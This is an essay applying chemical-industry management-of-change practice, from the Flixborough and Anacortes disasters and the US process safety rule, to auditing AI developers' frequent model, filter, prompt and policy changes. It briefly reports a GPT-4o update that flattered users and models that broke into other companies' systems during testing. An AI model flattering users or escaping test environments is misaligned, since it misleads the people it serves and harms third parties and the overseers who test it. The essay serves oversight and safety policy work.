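# Auditing management of change at AI developers whose models and procedures change monthly

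## Management of change and the audits that check it

Management of change is a written procedure for handling a proposed modification before or as it takes effect. The organisation identifies the modification, assesses its risk, approves or refuses it, records it and follows it up. Chemical plants and refineries have built such procedures since the 1970s, and auditors visit periodically to check that the procedures are adequate and that staff follow them.

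An audit describes an organisation at one point in time. Developers of advanced AI change their systems, safeguards and internal rules within weeks, so an audit may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. One way around this is to audit how the developer manages change, and the process industries have half a century of experience with that.

### Flixborough

Management of change owes much of its standing to an accident at a works near the English village of Flixborough, where Nypro (UK) Limited made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. The fullest account is the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of a Court of Inquiry that sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses.

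One section of the works passed cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, through a row of six reactors at 155°C and a pressure of about 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is roughly one atmosphere). Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid flowed down the row by gravity. Short pipes 28 inches across joined the reactors, and each pipe had a bellows, a concertina-like joint that lets hot metal expand.

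On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor. The plant manager inspected it the next morning and found a crack about six feet long. Those at a meeting that morning decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe and restart. Only the area engineer was seriously concerned about restarting before anyone knew why the steel had cracked or whether the other five reactors had the same fault. They saw the bypass as "a routine plumbing job", in the Court's phrase, and nobody noticed that its two ends would be at different heights.

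The openings measured 28 inches, and the largest suitable pipe on site measured 20. Nypro's staff calculated that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and, if straight, hold the pressure. But the fitters had to weld three lengths into a dog-leg to cope with the drop between the reactors, and a bent pipe between two bellows behaves quite differently under pressure. The liquid pushed on the ends with a force of about 38 tonnes, the offset turned that force into a twisting moment, and the bellows took a sideways load they were not designed to take. Nobody calculated these effects, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the relevant British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which clearly warned against using two bellows out of line without adequate support for the pipe. The area engineer sketched proper supports, but nobody built them and he did not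 insist. The pipe went into service resting on the scaffold poles that the fitters had used to support it during assembly.

Staff then filled the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm², slightly above working pressure, and found no leaks. The British Standard called for a test of strength, not just tightness, at 1.3 times the design pressure or more, which would have exceeded the 11 kg/cm² at which the safety valve opened. The Court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster. The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April, less than five days after the leak was discovered.

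The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer and the person best placed to object, had left early in the year, and Nypro had not yet replaced him. A colleague with electrical qualifications was co-ordinating the department, and the two most senior managers were chemical engineers. Nypro had arranged for its engineers to consult a senior engineer at a Coal Board subsidiary, but nobody consulted him about the bypass. He told the Court that he would have insisted on examining the other reactors first. That would have kept the plant shut for several days, and the Court believed, "although we cannot be certain", that somebody would have seen what was wrong with the pipe in that time.

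The bypass ran for two months without trouble, though one witness noticed that it seemed to lift slightly off its poles under pressure. At the end of May the plant shut down to repair a leak elsewhere, and on Saturday 1 June, during the restart, the bypass ruptured. The escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud, which ignited at about 4.53 pm. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, injured 36 others on the site, and damaged 1,821 houses. Many more people would have died on an ordinary working day.

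The bypass was the most conspicuous of several changes at Nypro that nobody treated as changes. *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* (Mundy, 2024) traces the crack in the reactor to the way staff had dealt with an earlier small leak. They sprayed the outside of the reactor with cooling water containing an additive rich in nitrates, which cracked the steel. At start-up, at least one technician habitually let the pressure climb to 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before venting it. The Court considered this harmless in the plant as originally designed, but with the bypass in place it took the pressure past the highest figure at which anyone had tested the new pipe. Mundy also counts the works engineer's resignation as a change that needed managing. Outside a chemical works, the water spray, the venting habit and the resignation may be more useful examples than the bypass, since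 none of them looks like an engineering project.

### The disputed cause

Why the bypass failed that afternoon has never been settled. The Court considered two explanations. Under the "20-inch hypothesis", the bypass failed on its own, under more severe pressure and temperature than it had previously experienced. Under the "8-inch hypothesis", which Nypro's experts argued, a fire weakened a smaller pipe nearby, the pipe failed, and the resulting explosion brought down the bypass. The Court preferred the first because it found one improbable event easier to believe than a succession of them. Within days of the report's publication, the MP Sir Bernard Braine told the Commons that experts were already criticising its findings on the precise cause (Hansard, 1975). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has since left the question open. HSE's *Flixborough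 (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* says that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have caused the rupture.

The finding about the modification is the same whichever hypothesis is correct. The Court learned from the people concerned that they had made the modification between 28 March and 1 April without the necessary calculations, a drawing or a strength test. Both hypotheses also include the failure of the bypass and the main escape of cyclohexane that came with it.

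The dispute affects how much a proper review could be expected to have achieved. Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, a retrospective for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, judges that a change procedure combined with sound design principles "would almost certainly have prevented the disaster". If the bypass failed by itself, that judgement is hard to disagree with. If an explosion knocked it down, a well-made bypass may or may not have survived, and there would still have been a fire and an explosion. Flixborough is therefore very good evidence that competent people can make a dangerous change without noticing the danger, but weaker evidence of how much harm a review procedure prevents.

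### From the inquiry to law

The Court did not recommend management of change in the modern sense. According to Turney, it recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant, and that a competent person inspect and test any pressure system holding hazardous materials after a significant modification and before its return to use. It also asked for special care over decisions normally made by the holder of a vacant post. These recommendations address the quality of the modified plant and of the people in charge, but not the step that failed first at Nypro, noticing that there was something to review.

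According to Turney, the first published call for a procedure appeared in the opening issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, in the months after the explosion. It argued that every works should have a system for checking proposals, "however small", to change operating procedures and process conditions as well as equipment. Imperial Chemical Industries, which ran similar plants, reviewed its own controls without waiting for the Court. It found that it handled large projects well, because they needed money from senior management, but handled cheap modifications much less well. It therefore required a written safety assessment for every modification, signed by the plant manager and the plant engineer. Other British operators of high-risk plants came to treat this as the standard.

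Legislation took longer. Britain set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, whose work led to rules on notifying the authorities of hazardous installations. The European Community adopted the Seveso Directive on major accident hazards after Flixborough and the 1976 chemical release at Seveso in Italy. The United States acted later, as the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). OSHA began special inspections after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 and a serious release in West Virginia in 1985, and concluded that inspectors had to look at management systems as well as the physical condition of plants. In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and required OSHA to issue a process safety standard whose minimum elements included written procedures to manage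 change. The standard took effect on 26 May 1992.

The report on the special inspections made an argument that applies well beyond chemicals. It warned that detailed technical specifications "tend to freeze technology" and might even reduce employers' efforts on safety, and it favoured standards that address how a company manages its production as a whole. OSHA's rule takes this approach. It rarely prescribes a pipe thickness or a pressure, and instead requires employers to have procedures, follow them and keep evidence that they did. This suits a regulator who expects the technology to keep changing, but it makes the quality of the result depend heavily on the employer's own judgement, which somebody then has to check.

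### What the American rule requires

The current text stands in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which is section 1910.119 of title 29. Paragraph (l) deals with change. It obliges the employer to establish and implement written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a process under the rule. Before any such change the procedures must make sure that somebody has addressed five matters:

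- the technical basis for the change;
- its impact on safety and health;
- any modifications to operating procedures;
- the period of time for which the change is necessary;
- the authorisation that the change requires.

The employer must then inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, including maintenance staff and contractors, before the process or the affected part of it starts up. If the change makes the written process safety information or the operating procedures out of date, the employer must update them. Paragraph (i) also requires a safety review before start-up if a modification is significant enough to alter the safety information. That review confirms, among other things, that the construction matches the design and that the modification has met the requirements of paragraph (l).

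The rule exempts "replacements in kind", each defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification", so a fitter who swaps a worn valve for another of the same specification needs no change review. A 20-inch dog-leg in place of a reactor between 28-inch openings could never have qualified, but in less obvious cases the exemption is only as reliable as the specification used to check the new part.

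Paragraph (l) is short and does not specify a method of assessment, the rank of the person who approves a change, or a level of risk above which a change must be refused. A non-binding appendix fills some of these gaps. A checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a formal hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The appendix treats any operation outside the established limits of pressure, temperature or flow as a change, and its examples of equipment changes include revisions to computer programs. Its firmest guidance is on temporary changes. It notes that these "have caused a number of catastrophes" and tend to become permanent without a time limit and somebody to monitor it.

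### The steps of a change review

Companies divide the work in different ways, but most procedures come down to five steps.

1. **Recognise.** Somebody has to see that a piece of work is a change and bring it into the procedure. Screening follows, which decides whether the change needs a full risk assessment, and replacements in kind drop out at this point. Nypro never got this far with the bypass.
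2. **Assess.** People with the right knowledge work out what the change could do. Mundy puts much weight on mixing disciplines: to foresee the nitrate cracking, a review would probably have needed both a chemist who knew the water treatment and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes. The assessors also need the final design in front of them. Nypro's calculations were for a pipe of a different shape.
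3. **Approve.** A person with the authority to refuse accepts the change or sends it back. Mundy's rule is that the more risk remains, the more senior that person should be.
4. **Implement.** Staff make the change as approved, train the people it affects and check the result before putting it to use.
5. **Close out.** Somebody completes the outstanding actions and corrects the documents. A temporary change comes out on its due date or goes through review again. The supports that the area engineer sketched would, in a working system, have been an open action against the bypass, and the plant could not have restarted until somebody dealt with it.

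Each step should appear in the change record, the document or log entry that shows what changed and why, who assessed it, who approved it and what remains to be done. Mundy describes computerised systems that hold a change at each stage until a person with the right competence has signed. He also notes that in every such system, reviews that are too slow delay all changes, including safety improvements, and people start to bypass the reviews. The problem is acute in plants that run day and night, and some of them allow an emergency route, with a shortened review at once and a fuller one at the first opportunity.

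### Auditing the procedure

Paragraph (o) of the US rule requires the employer to certify, at least every three years, that it has evaluated its compliance with the whole standard to verify that its procedures "are adequate and are being followed". At least one person who knows the process must take part in the audit, and the auditors must write up their findings. The employer must document its response to each finding and the correction of each deficiency, and must keep the two most recent reports. Paragraph (o) does not require an outside auditor. The non-binding appendix advises that the lead auditor be impartial towards the site and that the team combine document review with inspection and interviews, so that it can compare what people do with what the company has written down.

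The rule that requires an audit every three years also requires the employer to certify every year that its operating procedures are current, and to revalidate its hazard analysis, the systematic study of what could go wrong in the process, at least every five years. Change reviews have no fixed interval because one is due before every change. These reviews keep the hazard analysis accurate between revalidations. If the employer makes a change without a review, the analysis may be out of date, and the people who rely on it have no way to tell.

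An examination of this kind is a process audit, which checks whether an organisation follows an adequate procedure, whereas a product test checks whether the thing itself is sound. Neither can replace the other. At Flixborough, the bypass passed a leak test, which is a product test, but an auditor who asked that same week for the calculations, the drawing and the name of whoever had approved the design would have found almost none of them. An auditor reading files in February would not have discovered the crack in the reactor, because finding it required someone to look at the steel.

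### The terms at an AI developer

The US rule applies to processes that use listed chemicals, or flammable gases and liquids, above set quantities, so it does not cover AI development. A developer could still adopt its structure.

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or computer code. Post-training is further training after the initial round that shapes the model's behaviour and skills. A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use or restricting access. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as assist a cyberattack. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models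 and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold.

In these terms, a capability evaluation is a product test. It gives a result for one version of a model under the test's conditions. A process auditor at the same company would want to know whether staff evaluated the version that went to customers, whether anyone considered a new evaluation after the latest round of post-training, and who had the authority to decide that none was needed.

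## What changes at an AI developer, and how often

At an AI developer, editing one line in a settings file can change a product for every customer at once without anyone outside the team noticing. Most changes at a chemical works are easier to see, such as a new pipe or an empty desk. A change procedure that starts only when the developer launches a new model would miss most of the changes below.

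### The model and its training

New weights, the numbers that make up a model, are the easiest change to recognise because they usually come with a new name and an announcement. They can also take a developer past one of its own risk thresholds. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development.

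The version that goes on sale may also differ from the one people tried a week earlier. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and abandoned tasks. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three to four days before launch, and that some reviewers had probably missed them (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Keverenge does not report what the changes were. An auditor would want to know what changed and when the last capability evaluations were run.

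Post-training data and reward signals affect a model's behaviour more than its skills. A reward signal is the score used in training to favour some of a model's answers over others, and one that gives too much weight to users' approval tends to produce flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the work of the Future Society, a policy organisation, reports that the model told a user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them. A test for dangerous skills would not have detected this flattery.

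Retraining can also reduce risk. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI added a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation to ordinary ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026), compliance with safety policy in difficult conversations with minors rose from 77–80% to 91–94%. OpenAI kept the existing model in its work and coding products, so it was running two somewhat different models under almost the same name.

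### Prompts, filters, tools and serving software

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words. Changing it takes minutes and needs no training. Coding tools also read standing instructions from files in the customer's project. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* records on 18 September 2026 that the tool now reads a different file if a project lacks the usual instruction file. Text that the tool used to ignore can now influence what it does, though the effect on risk is probably slight.

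Filters on inputs and outputs can matter as much as the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as one model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos is available only to approved users in fields such as cybersecurity. Loosening Fable's filters could therefore give the public much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted customers, even if the weights stay the same. Developers adjust filters often, and for good commercial reasons. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Anthropic claimed when it launched version 5.2 in November that Fable's safeguards were as robust as before and blocked fewer harmless requests. A reviewer would need evidence for both parts of that claim.

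A model's tools and internet access determine what effects its mistakes can have. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, ChatGPT Work gained the ability on 25 August 2026 to act on websites where the user has signed in and to start a task when an email arrives. A mistake can now lead to a wrong action on a user's account, and a stranger may be able to start a task by sending an email.

Serving software runs the model and passes requests to it. Most changes to this software are routine. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that on 28 October it raised the largest request its main interface accepts from 32 to 128 megabytes. The change is probably harmless, but someone should check that the filters still work on requests four times as large.

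### The company around the model

Staff can use a new model, including to build its successor, long before customers can. Any flaw may then spread into the next model or the company's own safeguards. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară* reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using newly trained models to create later ones. Without such a rule, a change in internal deployment may just be an engineer selecting a different model from a menu.

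Test environments are supposed to let a model attempt something harmful without doing damage, but they sometimes fail. HotNews.ro mentions models that broke into other companies' systems during testing. A change to a test's network settings can let a model attack real systems. It can also shift the scores, so that this month's results can't be compared with last month's.

Staff roles change too. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building and running its most advanced models to work such as alignment, which tries to make models behave as intended. The move is meant to lower risk and may well do so. But those employees presumably know things about the systems they are leaving, and Nypro's vacant engineering post shows why an auditor should ask who has taken over their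 work.

Written policies set the rules that everyone else at an AI developer enforces. The Hans India's *Upcoming AI Updates in November 2026* (2026) lists a revision of Anthropic's usage policy due on 12 November. After even a one-sentence addition to such a policy, filters can still block a use that is now permitted or allow one that is now forbidden. Developers also revise their safety frameworks, which set the thresholds for all the other changes.

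### Counting the named releases

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each current model an earliest retirement date, which appears to fall exactly one year after launch. Subtracting a year gives launch dates that agree with the 30 June date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) and with the entry for Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's *Announcements*. OpenAI publishes a dated list of releases, and Mynavi News dates GPT-6.2 to 17 November. The table covers general-purpose language models from June to November 2026. It leaves out voice and image models and counts each Fable model and its Mythos counterpart as one model.

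| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | |
| 9 July | | GPT-5.6 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | |
| 3 September | | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | |
| 29 September | | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | |
| 26 October | | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | |
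| 17 November | | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

Anthropic made eight releases in 153 days, an average of 22 days apart, with gaps of 6 to 39 days. The average depends a little on which releases are counted. It is 28 days for Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which span 111 days, but that series omits Sonnet 5. It is about 25 days for the twelve releases starting with Opus 4.6 on 5 February. OpenAI made six releases in 131 days, an average of 26 days apart, or 23 if the conversational GPT-6.2 of 23 November counts separately. Both companies therefore release a model every three to four weeks. At that pace, either would release 40 to 50 models in the three years that the American process safety rule allows between audits.

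These figures show how often a review is due, but they are a poor guide to how much risk each release adds. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 is much weaker at cybersecurity tasks than the Opus models already on sale, so its launch probably raised cyber risk very little.

Retiring a model is also a change. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that GPT-5.6 will leave ChatGPT on 23 December, 167 days after its release, because OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old to free computing power. Every product built on the old model has to move to a new one.

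The pace of change may slow for flagship models. According to Rojas, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next major model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The models already on sale remain available, and the announcement does not prevent further updates to them.

### Updates without a name

Nobody outside the developers knows how many smaller changes they make. *Proportional oversight* comes closest to counting them. The researchers read 143 changelogs, the developers' published notes on what they had changed, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. They judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk and that only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. The first figure is high partly because it includes updates that only made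 a model available to more people, such as an iPhone app. The total must be an underestimate, because the researchers could count only what the companies chose to publish.

Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps contain eleven entries on seven dates in November 2026. None is a new model, but one lets users in the United States link their bank accounts to Claude, and another gives business customers an existing feature that lets Claude see a user's screen and operate desktop programs. According to the same notes, Anthropic also offers a version of the desktop app that updates about once a day.

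Some changes do not appear in any release notes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had a model decide how much to invest in invented start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, then repeated the test a year later with the same model identifier, the name a customer's software uses to call a model. The bias towards founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Facchini attributes this to the provider's ability to alter the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings while the model and its name stay the same. Only one model was still available under its old identifier for this comparison, and a bias in investment decisions is very different from a dangerous capability. Even so, a customer who relied on the first result had no way to know it was out of date. An auditor needs the developer's internal logs to count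 such changes properly.

### Code that AI writes

Filters, test environments and serving software all consist of code, and AI now writes much of it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and it doesn't show how much the total amount of code has grown.

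*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the volume of changes at a different kind of firm, a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code, so it already serves as a rough change record. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

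Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Not all of that increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate of the AI tools' effect was a factor of 1.46. Even that estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. Reviewers have to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause, and the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

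The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that drew a written human comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

The proportion of pull requests at the company that undid an earlier one declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects and incidents. This evidence is even weaker for safety work, because people can only undo a fault once someone notices it. Customers complain quickly about a broken web page, but a filter could let through one dangerous request in a thousand for months before anyone notices.

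Studies elsewhere give mixed evidence on how much effort people put into reviewing AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Both findings can be true if AI-written code takes more work to review properly but often isn't reviewed.

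### Where the chemical comparison breaks down

An AI developer most resembles a chemical works in how changes escape attention. Small changes look routine, and changes that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. At Nypro, a tolerated venting practice became a hazard once the bypass was in place. At an AI developer, a longer input limit, a looser filter and access to signed-in websites could each pass a sensible review and still be dangerous together.

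An AI developer has a clear advantage over a plant in keeping records of changes. Version-control software, which stores every past state of the code, can log exactly which lines changed, when, and under whose account, whereas Nypro's record was a chalk drawing on a floor. A developer can also return to the previous version without rebuilding anything, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while a plant has to shut down and cut out steel.

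Rolling back an update restores the earlier software but does not undo what the update did in the meantime. *Proportional oversight* cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers. An AI model with access to email or bank accounts could take actions that restoring an earlier version would not reverse. The developer also needs an older version to return to, and may have reassigned the computing power that version ran on.

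The comparison is weakest on assessment. Engineers could have calculated the forces on the Flixborough bypass from a drawing and a textbook before anyone cut a pipe. An AI developer cannot calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's answers. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses a related difficulty, which is that even after the change, experts may be unable to say why the new version answers the same input differently. The developer therefore has to make the change first, on a copy that customers cannot reach, and then test the result. These tests sample a practically unlimited range of inputs, whereas a pressure test checks for one known kind of failure. Assessment "before the change" therefore has to mean assessment before anyone, including the developer's own staff, relies on the new model.

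Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can later release a corrected version, but they cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded or stop those people from removing the safeguards. The same is true of stolen weights.

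## Deciding which changes need a review

Screening is the decision on whether a change needs a full risk assessment. It has to be quick because every change goes through it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer ended up producing about 44 pull requests a month, so a hundred such developers would produce about 4,400. If a full assessment took one person one working day, assessing all of them would require about 210 people working full-time.

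### What a screener decides

A screener starts with a short description of the change that states what will be different, why, for how long, and which existing risk assessment covers that part of the system. In a chemical plant, the screener usually asks whether the work is a replacement in kind. That question is easy to answer when an AI developer swaps a failed server for an identical one, but it is little use for a new round of post-training, because nobody can specify a model's behaviour closely enough to check the new weights against the specification. A developer can instead ask whether the change could make the current risk assessment wrong, which is broadly how the American rule for nuclear plants works.

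Suppose a developer's assessment rests on the argument that its model can provide a good deal of information about dangerous chemistry, but a filter blocks the relevant requests. Replacing a server with an identical one doesn't affect that argument. Loosening the filter directly undermines it and needs a full assessment. Changing how the software splits long requests may affect it, depending on whether the filter checks the pieces or the whole request.

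The screener can let a change proceed with an entry in the log, give it to one reviewer with a checklist, send it for a full assessment, or return it if the description has too little detail to judge. If the screener can't tell whether a change matters, the change should get a full assessment, so that uncertainty doesn't lead to less scrutiny.

Screeners can err by letting a dangerous change through or by sending so many changes for review that staff start to evade the system. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of those 4,400 changes is dangerous, and that screeners flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. They would send about 258 changes a month for review, of which 218 would be harmless, and would miss four dangerous ones.

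People who see that five in six reviews find no problems will look for ways to avoid them. They can split a change into pieces that each look trivial, or call it a bug fix. Looser criteria would reduce complaints but let more of the dangerous changes skip review. Managers tend to feel pressure only to loosen the criteria, because a needless review annoys somebody the same day, while a missed change may do no visible harm for months.

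### The drum at Anacortes

On 25 November 1998, a fire at the Equilon Enterprises oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killed six people. *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, describes the decisions that led to it.

The fire broke out in a delayed coking unit, which turns heavy, tar-like oil into lighter products such as petrol. A tarry residue collects in a drum several storeys high. Normally the operators fill one drum, divert the oil to an empty one, and cool the full drum with steam and then water until the residue sets into coke, a solid like coal. They then open the drum at both ends and cut the coke out.

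On 24 November a storm cut off the refinery's power. One drum had been filling for about an hour and was roughly 7% full. Power returned after two hours but steam took another ten, and by then the oil in the pipe to the drum had begun to solidify. The operators couldn't get steam into the drum by the normal route. They also couldn't cool it in the normal way, because steam opens the passages through the tar that the cooling water flows through.

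The refinery had also dealt with a partly filled drum in 1996. That time, staff pumped in water, and when they opened the drum, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke came out. An internal team recommended written procedures for cooling and emptying partly filled drums, but the refinery never completed them.

So in 1998 the supervisor had no procedure to follow, but he knew about the earlier accident. He told the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand. The next morning he and the operators met to work out how to empty it, with no engineer present. The exposed part of the bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside of the drum showed about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (about 430°C) for a typical full drum. They concluded that the inside wasn't very hot and that they could open the drum after injecting some steam through a hose. They kept as few people nearby as possible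 and made the workers who removed the bolts wear breathing apparatus, in case the steam had not driven off all the toxic compounds.

Only the tar next to the wall had cooled. The core was still hot enough to break down the oil, and a pocket of hot, volatile oil had built up under pressure. When an operator lowered the bottom cover, vapour escaped and caught fire. The fire killed the supervisor, an operator and four contract workers. The drum had been standing for less than two days, and according to CSB, heat-transfer calculations would have shown that it needed weeks to cool on its own.

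These people worked carefully and without rushing. They discussed the danger, decided against adding water because of what had happened in 1996, and took precautions against the hazards they foresaw. In effect they invented a new operating procedure, but nobody recognised it as a change. CSB believes that a team with experience of operations, safety procedures and engineering calculations could have avoided the fire. That judgement was made in hindsight, and the bulletin does not fully investigate the causes. But an engineer who asked how long a drum of hot tar takes to cool would have had a good chance of stopping the work.

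### Deviations and limits

CSB says a change procedure has to cover abnormal situations, new ways of working and departures from standard operating conditions, as well as new equipment. On its own, this rule would bring almost everything into the procedure, since plants rarely run exactly as written for a whole day. CSB therefore recommends that operating procedures set limits for process variables, such as temperature and pressure, in all common tasks. Staff who know the limits can tell when a deviation is large enough to need a review. At Anacortes, a single limit against opening any drum that had not gone through the full cooling sequence might have been enough.

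The bulletin also quotes guidance on planned deviations from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. Under this guidance, staff should explain the deviation and its reasons, hazards, control measures and duration. A manager senior enough for the risk should approve it, and somebody should write down exactly which deviation is allowed.

CSB's other case shows why the written record matters. In October 1998, sludge blocked a reactor at CONDEA Vista's detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore, about three months after the plant had changed its process. A chemist and an engineer studied the sludge and recommended dissolving it in water. After operators added the water, the shift supervisor and the process supervisor agreed by telephone to inject a short burst of steam too. The night shift received a one-line written instruction and injected steam continuously. The reactor exploded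 and four people were hurt. The specialists' water plan had flaws of its own, but the steam was a new change made while that plan was under way, and no specialist reviewed it.

An AI developer could set similar limits by listing the network addresses a model under test may reach, the normal range for the share of requests a filter blocks, and the versions and settings the last risk assessment covered. An engineer who opens the test network for an hour to install a missing program, or switches off a slow filter during an outage, probably sees this as getting things working again, much as Equilon's staff saw emptying a drum. With written limits, the engineer can know that a review is due without having to sense danger.

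### From compute multiples to judgement

Developers' published safety frameworks mostly address the narrower question of when a model needs a new assessment for severe risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine had provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all initially used numerical thresholds to decide when a new assessment was due.

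The number was a multiple of effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train a model if training methods had not improved. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). It also required one every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better tools. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model was at least fourfold ahead, on that measure, of the last model assessed comprehensively, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's first framework,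 from December 2023, used a twofold threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

How often such a trigger fires depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a twofold trigger fires after 3.8 months, a fourfold trigger after 7.6 and a sixfold trigger after 9.8. If progress were twice as fast, these intervals would halve, while a fixed calendar interval would stay the same. But effective compute is hard to estimate, and it captures little of the gains made after the initial training. Anthropic had no good measure of those gains, so version 2.2 of the policy counted them in months.

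Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in version 3.0, in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force from 8 July, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic commits to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It makes a similar commitment for internal models, within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater risks of the kinds that matter most inside the company. It does not put a number on "significantly". At one release every 22 days, four to eight models would come out between risk reports.

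Under the same policy, Anthropic commits to keeping its safeguards as its last report described them, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones, generally in the next report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. CSB would recognise the attention to deviations. But a public report several months later can't replace an internal review before the change, so an auditor would have to find out whether Anthropic also carries out such reviews.

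Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff screen various checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, after a post-training run for meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance. They look at general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin, and may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. A later version needs another full assessment before external release if it shows such an increase and the company believes the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

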